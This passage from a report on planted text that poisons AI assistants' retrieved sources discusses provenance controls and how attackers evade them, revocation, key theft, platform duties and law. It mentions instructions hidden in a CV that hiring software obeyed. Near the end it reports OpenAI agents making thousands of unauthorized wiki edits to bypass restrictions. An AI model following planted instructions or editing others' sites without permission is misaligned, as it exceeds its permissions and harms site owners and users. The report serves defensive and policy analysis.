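| Ignoring accounts under four days old | Delayed, then retrievable for one day | Newcomers' corrections |
| Ignoring claims that cite domains under a month old | Caught | Claims about new organisations that cite their own sites |
| Holding back edits with high revert risk | Depends on the score | Good edits with high scores |
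| Reference-risk score for the page | Probably missed | None, if the score barely moves |
| Barring low-trust text from triggering actions | Missed, because the harm is a false answer | None from answers |

An attacker can get past all the controls that catch the edit by waiting or by citing a different source. If nobody removed the sentence for a year, holding it back for a week would only delay it. Citing an older website would avoid the rule about new domains.

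These results also assume that the assistant gets its text directly from Wikipedia. If it reads a search engine's copy, the revision may be unknown, and most of the controls stop working.

### Withdrawing text that others have copied

Deleting a signed text doesn't delete copies of it, and their signatures stay valid. An index therefore needs *revocation notices*, which mark texts that nobody should use any more, and a way to find every chunk that came from a revoked text.

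Xu, Zhou and colleagues store six facts with each vector: its document, the source and version, the batch in which it arrived, the embedding model's version, the larger text it was cut from, and its own number. When an operator learns that a text is bad, the system stops returning the matching chunks and physically deletes them later. They tested three ways of withdrawing text, and each removed all the planted text. Withdrawing everything from the bad source also removed about 83% of the clean text, withdrawing everything in the same batch removed about 43%, and withdrawing only the bad items removed none. The last option works only if the operator knows exactly which items are bad. If someone has stolen a publisher's password, the operator may have to withdraw the whole source.

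If the operator restores an old backup, the deleted text comes back. Xu, Zhou and colleagues therefore keep a *tombstone*, a note that an item is withdrawn, for as long as any copy of the item exists. The system has to check the tombstones whenever it restores or rebuilds the index.

Text that a model wrote from the bad source is harder to find. LightRAG's descriptions don't record their source documents, so an operator who withdraws a document can't tell which descriptions to remove and may have to rebuild them all. MemLineage's records of influence would help, and a similar record in Bob's planning document would have led back to Eve's report.

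The web has no general system of revocation notices. For Wikipedia, an operator could use Wikimedia Enterprise's live feed of changes and treat each revert as a notice. That would shorten the delay between a volunteer correcting a page and the assistant using the correction, but only for operators that follow the feed.

### Privacy, newcomers and stolen keys

Provenance records would provide more information about authors if every editor had to prove their identity, but that requirement could endanger people who write about their own government or employer. Permanent logs increase that danger. For example, anyone who signs through Sigstore with an email account puts that address in a public log, and nobody can remove it.

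A pseudonym protects people better than a legal name. An editor can build a record over years under one account or key without giving a legal name, roughly as on Wikipedia. But newcomers are at a disadvantage. A rule based on account age can't distinguish BridgeFan88 from a local resident who opens an account to correct the bridge's inspection result. If the assistant ignores both, it excludes the correction along with the false sentence. Holding back all edits for the same time treats all editors equally, and review by an experienced editor can let the correction through sooner.

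Stolen keys are dangerous because the thief's signatures are valid. Trusted time-stamps limit the damage by letting a reader check whether someone signed a text before or after the theft, but only once the key's owner has noticed the theft. A public log of signatures can help the owner notice if somebody watches it.

An organisation can also require more than one key to change a text. In the signed updates that Feretzakis and Papaspyridis studied, one key is enough to add a new text, but changing an existing one takes several editors' signatures. Suppose each key has a 5% chance of being stolen in a year, and a change needs two of three keys. If the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least two is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. The chance could be close to 5% if all three editors keep their keys on the same server. A thief with only one key could still leave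 the true inspection report alone and add a false one next to it.

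## What do platform operators owe the AI systems that read their pages?

Provenance records and removal notices help only if someone publishes them and someone else reads them, and no general rule determines who has to do either. When a moderator deletes a planted comment, every assistant that would have fetched it benefits, but the moderator is usually unpaid, while the AI companies make money. It is probably fairest for the people closest to the text to fix it and for the companies that profit from reading it to pay for that work.

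How far that goes depends on the relationship between the source and the assistant:

| Relationship | Who controls the source text | Who decides what the assistant reads | Who earns money from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer wiki that assistants read for free | Volunteer editors | The AI company | The AI company |
| Forum that sells its data | Members and volunteer moderators, under the owner's rules | The AI company | The forum's owner and the AI company |
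| Search engine that writes the answer | Website owners | The search engine | The search engine |
| Vendor whose assistant reads a customer's drive | The customer's staff and guests | The vendor's software, within the sources the customer connects | The vendor |

### Who acts and who pays

Tingwei Zhang, one of the WARP researchers, told 404 Media that embarrassing answers hurt AI companies and that "it's more their problem to solve". Zhang's colleague Hal Triedman said that language models "export their trust" to the moderators of sites like Wikipedia and Reddit. On this view, a company that chooses to rely on strangers' comments should bear the risk.

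The best argument for putting duties on platforms is efficiency. Deleting a poisoned comment at the source protects every assistant once its copy of the page is up to date, whereas each AI company has to screen out the comment separately. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. A busy forum may well be able to remove an obvious fake more cheaply than AI companies can screen it out.

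AI companies have cheap precautions too. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a party is negligent if it skips a precaution for which

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. For checking all the user-generated content that Co-STORM reads, B is about 0.021 cents per question at the call price assumed earlier. If a poisoned answer leads someone to waste $10 on a useless supplement, the check pays for itself by preventing one such answer in about 48,000 questions. Nobody has measured how often this happens on real questions, or how many planted comments the check would catch.

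Making AI companies pay for every false answer could also lead them to stop reading forums and small websites altogether. Their users would then lose the honest restaurant tips along with the planted ones.

### A volunteer wiki

Wikipedia's editors have made no deal with AI companies, and the site "makes no guarantee of validity" in its general disclaimer. Editors who fix articles in their spare time don't seem to owe anything to a company whose software copies their work. They also can't tell which assistants have read a false sentence, so they couldn't warn the people who received it.

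The Wikimedia Foundation is in a different position because it runs the servers and sells a data service. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's cofounder, wants AI companies to "pay their fair share" because "hammering us with millions of requests costs real money", according to AFP's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says* (2026). Khattar and Kostakis report in *Mining the commons* (2026) that automated programs account for 65% of Wikimedia's most resource-intensive traffic. The Foundation is now slowing some of the programs that copy its pages, according to The New York Times' *Wikipedia Is Battling for the Soul of the Internet* (2026).

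Payments for servers don't automatically reach the editors who remove false statements. Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's data service, earned $8.3 million in the 2024–25 financial year, or 4% of the Foundation's revenue. Split among the more than 100,000 active editors, that would be at most $83 each, before costs.

Reviewing every edit, as AI companies might want, would cost far more. People make about three edits to Wikipedia every second, according to Wikimedia Enterprise, or roughly 259,000 a day. Checking each one for a minute would take 4,320 hours a day. At $20 an hour, that would cost about $31.5 million a year, nearly four times what the service earned. The extra cost would be lower because volunteers and automated tools already do part of this work, and it would still be a small expense for Google or Microsoft.

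Some critics object to the sales themselves. The blogger Youssuff Quips (2026) calls the service a betrayal because it sells privileged access to work the Foundation doesn't own, and writes that "volunteers are working for big tech for free". Wikimedia replies that charging heavy commercial users keeps donors from subsidizing them. The articles remain free to copy, so the customers are paying for convenience and speed.

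Khattar and Kostakis support a levy on high-volume AI use, with some of the money going to smaller language editions and support for contributors. But they worry about secret terms and dependence on a few big customers, so they suggest capping the share of Wikimedia's budget that any one client can provide. That dependence looked remote in 2025, when 13 customers together provided 4% of revenue. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are now customers too, and Wikimedia hasn't published what they pay, according to TechInformed's *Wikimedia Enterprise brings Amazon, Meta and Microsoft into paid Wikipedia data access*.

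Volunteer editors can also stop working. In 2026, more than 700 of them signed a petition supporting the Wikimedia Foundation's staff union after layoffs in the team that builds their tools. Their ideas for a strike included halting routine maintenance, according to LatestLY's *Wikipedia Volunteers Threaten Strike After Wikimedia Foundation’s Community Tech Team Layoffs Decision*. This would let planted text stay up longer, and AI companies would have no contract with the editors to enforce.

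On October 29, 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation submitted a brief in the New York Times' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft (Wright, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation Tries to Save Itself From Oblivion*). The brief accepts that training a model on copied pages can be fair use, but argues that a chatbot fetching a page to answer a question must obey the page's license (Rijo, 2026, *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*). Wikipedia's license requires credit, which wouldn't stop an assistant from repeating a false sentence but would show the user where to look for it. The judge had not yet accepted the brief when Rijo wrote about it in early November.

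### A forum that sells its data

Reddit has a weaker case for refusing responsibility because AI companies pay it. Its 2024 filing to sell shares disclosed data licenses worth $203 million in total, over terms of two to three years. Constellation Research's *Wikimedia Enterprise adds more LLM providers* lists Google and OpenAI as partners. The volunteer moderators who keep the threads readable get none of that money.

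Reddit also has data that its moderators and customers can't see, such as which accounts share a network address. It could automatically flag old posts that gain a commercial link, as the suspected promoter's post on r/biohackers did.

A Reddit spokesperson told 404 Media that the company has been removing manipulated content for 20 years and that attempts to influence chatbots can backfire when users notice them. But that deterrent depends on people reading the thread, and an assistant may repeat a comment that no user took seriously.

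Reddit owes its customers reasonable effort and quick notice of what it removes. It can't promise that every comment is sincere, and customers who pay for forum posts know that. Triedman mentioned requiring biometric checks before anyone can comment, but made clear that this was not a recommendation. Such a rule would keep out some spammers, but it would also keep out people who ask about an illness or an abusive partner on Reddit because they can stay anonymous.

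### A search engine that writes the answer

Google decides how other people's pages rank, which words to show from them and how to combine them in an AI Overview. It can also correct the result faster than anyone else. For example, after a volunteer repaired Sam Altman's Wikipedia biography, only Google could fix its own knowledge panel.

A Munich court accepted much of this reasoning on May 28, 2026, in a case about an AI Overview that falsely linked two publishers to subscription scams. German courts have traditionally held a search engine liable for other people's pages only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The Munich judges treated the overview as Google's own content because Google's system combined the sources into a new account and made claims that none of the cited pages contained (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). The court issued a temporary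 injunction requiring Google to stop repeating the claims.

The court rejected Google's argument that users should check the facts themselves, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). Google plans to appeal. Its spokesperson, quoted by Security Management, said AI Overviews "are designed to reflect the information that exists on the web".

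Planted text is a harder case than the one in Munich, where the court was dealing with claims that Google's system had made up. An overview that repeats Germain's hot-dog ranking accurately reflects a page on the web, so Google could say that whoever published the lie is responsible for it. The court's other arguments still apply, because Google selects the page and presents its claim as an answer, and users could manage with ordinary links. Vetrugno points to similar rulings in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, and the Hamm case can go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

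### A vendor whose assistant reads its customers' files

A company that buys Copilot or Gemini Enterprise pays the vendor directly, and only the vendor can change how the assistant handles retrieved text. The vendor should block the routes by which data can leave, keep source links in answers and tell customers promptly about flaws. It can't reasonably expect the customer's employees to do this work by reviewing everything.

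The customer has duties too, because it decides who may write to the drive, which reports count as official and whether to connect everyone's email.

A software flaw that affects many customers should be the vendor's responsibility, even if an outsider wrote the planted document that exploits it. But if an employee with editing rights enters a false number and the assistant shows it with a link and the author's name, most of the responsibility lies with the employee and the company, as it would if a colleague had opened the file directly.

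### What the published terms offer

| Operator | Promise about the text | Notice of removals | Where to report a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikimedia Enterprise | None that it is true; customers get data to judge edits for themselves | Live feed of edits and deletions for paying customers | Engineers, for paying customers; anyone can edit or comment on the wiki |
| Reddit | None in its public terms | Developers must delete what users have deleted; the big licenses are confidential | Report buttons and moderators |
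| GitHub | None; it provides the service "as is" | Public advisories about known malicious packages, but none for deleted comments | Abuse reports |
| Google Search | None; its spam policy bans manipulation of AI responses | None to people who saw a false answer | Spam reports and feedback buttons |
| Microsoft Bing | None; its webmaster guidelines ban prompt injection | None to people who saw a false answer | Feedback forms, and a security team for software flaws |

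None of these public terms guarantees that the text is free of planted claims. Google's and Microsoft's rules are aimed at website owners and give no rights to users who get false answers.

Wikimedia comes closest to offering what an assistant needs, but its free plan updates full copies only monthly. Wikimedia also runs a free public stream of recent changes, so a small developer can learn of a removal sooner with some extra work. Both feeds show a revert as an ordinary edit, so the developer has to work out whether it corrected a false claim.

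Wikimedia Enterprise advises customers that a single revision can't establish much trust, even if a trusted editor made it, because trust grows as other editors revise the text. An assistant that uses the newest version as soon as it appears goes against this advice, which is a good reason to hold the AI company responsible for the result.

GitHub's advisories show that removal notices can work. When someone finds malicious code in a package, GitHub can list the package and its affected versions in a public database that developers' tools can check automatically. No comparable database exists for false manuals or planted bug reports.

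### The law in December 2026

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. Reddit is therefore usually safe from lawsuits over a member's false comment. The law also protects Reddit when it removes comments in good faith, but doesn't require it to remove them.

Section 230 protects a company from liability for information that comes from someone else, but not if the company is itself "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of that information. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said that it shouldn't protect what generative AI writes, but the Supreme Court hasn't decided the question. A company has a better claim to protection if its assistant quotes a planted comment word for word than if the assistant turns the comment into its own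 recommendation. Even without protection, the person suing would still have to show that the company broke a law, which would be difficult in a case about a bad restaurant recommendation.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, sites that host users' posts can lose their protection from liability if they know about illegal content and don't act quickly. They must give people a way to report it, but they don't have to monitor everything users post. False statements aren't always illegal, but a company that poses as a satisfied customer may be breaking EU consumer law, so a report about such a post could count as notice of illegal content.

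Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Wikipedia and Google Search, also have to assess and reduce certain large-scale risks. They have to consider deliberate manipulation of the service, including by fake or automated accounts. It is unclear whether Wikipedia has to consider harm that occurs later, in someone else's AI assistant.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate and robust and to resist attempts to manipulate them. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, so the recruiter's software that followed instructions hidden in a CV would probably be covered, though a chatbot that recommends restaurants would not. Article 15 uses "data poisoning" to mean tampering with training data, but it also covers inputs designed to make a model fail, a category that seems to fit planted text better.

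This duty was due to start on August 2, 2026. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed on amendments that delay it until December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. So no court has had a chance to apply it to planted text.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the EU market after December 9, 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim compensation if a defective product causes injury, damage to private property or loss of private data. If a defect and an attacker both contributed to the harm, the manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the victim by blaming the attacker.

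The directive wouldn't help Bob's company, because businesses can't claim and lost profits don't count. A person injured by a supplement that an assistant recommended would have a better case, but might lose because the directive doesn't treat information as a product. In 2021, the EU's top court ruled under the old directive against a reader whose skin reacted badly after she followed a newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on it for two to five hours, which should have said minutes. Courts will have to decide whether an assistant's bad advice is more like the newspaper's tip or a product defect.

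### What AI companies owe the sites they use

AI agents can also damage shared sources. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that in 2026 OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 unauthorized edits to DseWiki, a small German programming wiki. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the edits for weeks before the story came out, but OpenAI hasn't said when it learned of them.

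The wiki's volunteers began deleting the pages in June, but the agents kept posting. If a person spent one minute on each of 15,000 edits, cleaning up would take 250 hours. At $20 an hour, that would cost $5,000, which OpenAI could afford far more easily than a hobby site could. Deleting in bulk would be faster, but someone would still have to separate the agents' edits from genuine ones.

A later article, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026), describes close to 30 edits on a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built. Outside researchers found these edits too. The owner of a small site can't be expected to work out which company sent the agents, but that company can search its own logs.

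OpenAI treated the wiki episode as *misalignment*, a failure of its models to follow human intentions, rather than as a security incident. It had disclosed its agents' attack on the company Hugging Face the day after investigating it. OpenAI argued that the industry has no clear standard for reporting unexpected AI behavior, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026). On September 16, it published a voluntary framework and six reports in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*.

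The lack of an industry standard is a poor excuse for not telling the wiki's owner. OpenAI's software had changed someone else's website without permission, whatever the company called the event internally, and an email would have been enough notice. Tyler Johnston of the watchdog group Midas Project told Nolan that US transparency laws don't cover such events and that "voluntary disclosure has its limits".

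European law goes further. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki. But the article doesn't require developers to notify the wiki's owner, who needs to know first because other people's assistants may be reading the altered pages.

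### Candidate duties and who would pay

| Duty | Who would do it | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a live feed of changes | Large wikis, forums and code hosts | Commercial users of the feed, with free access for small developers |
| Send removal notices that distinguish false or planted text from other deletions | The same platforms | Forum owners from their license income; AI companies in the case of volunteer wikis |
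| Delete or refresh copies after a notice | AI companies and search engines | AI companies and search engines |
| Show the age of each passage, and when someone last edited it | Platforms supply the dates; search engines pass them on with snippets | Each from its own budget, since most already store the dates |
| Run a reporting channel for poisoned answers, with a deadline for a reply | AI companies and search engines | AI companies and search engines |
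| Fund moderation and better tools for moderators | Platform owners and an independent fund for volunteer wikis | Forum owners, plus AI companies in proportion to how much they retrieve |
| Close data leaks and warn affected customers | Vendors of workplace assistants | Vendors |
| Identify agents that edit, report unauthorized edits to the site's owner and help undo them | AI companies | AI companies |

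If a moderator deletes a comment because it contains somebody's home address, the removal notice should give only the comment's identification number, because repeating the deleted text would spread the address further. Moderators can't investigate every deletion, so they should be able to give "suspected promotion" as a reason, and members should be able to challenge the label if they think it is wrong.

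Moderation funding from AI companies could create conflicts of interest. A supplements forum might hesitate to restrict a topic if its funding depended on how often assistants retrieved its threads. Paying the money into an independent fund would weaken that incentive, and capping each company's contribution, as Khattar and Kostakis suggest for Wikimedia, would make it harder for one company to influence what volunteers remove.

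A small site like DseWiki can't run a live feed or negotiate a license. AI companies should therefore have a duty to refresh their copies of its pages, answer reports and clean up after their agents, even when they have no agreement with the site's owner.
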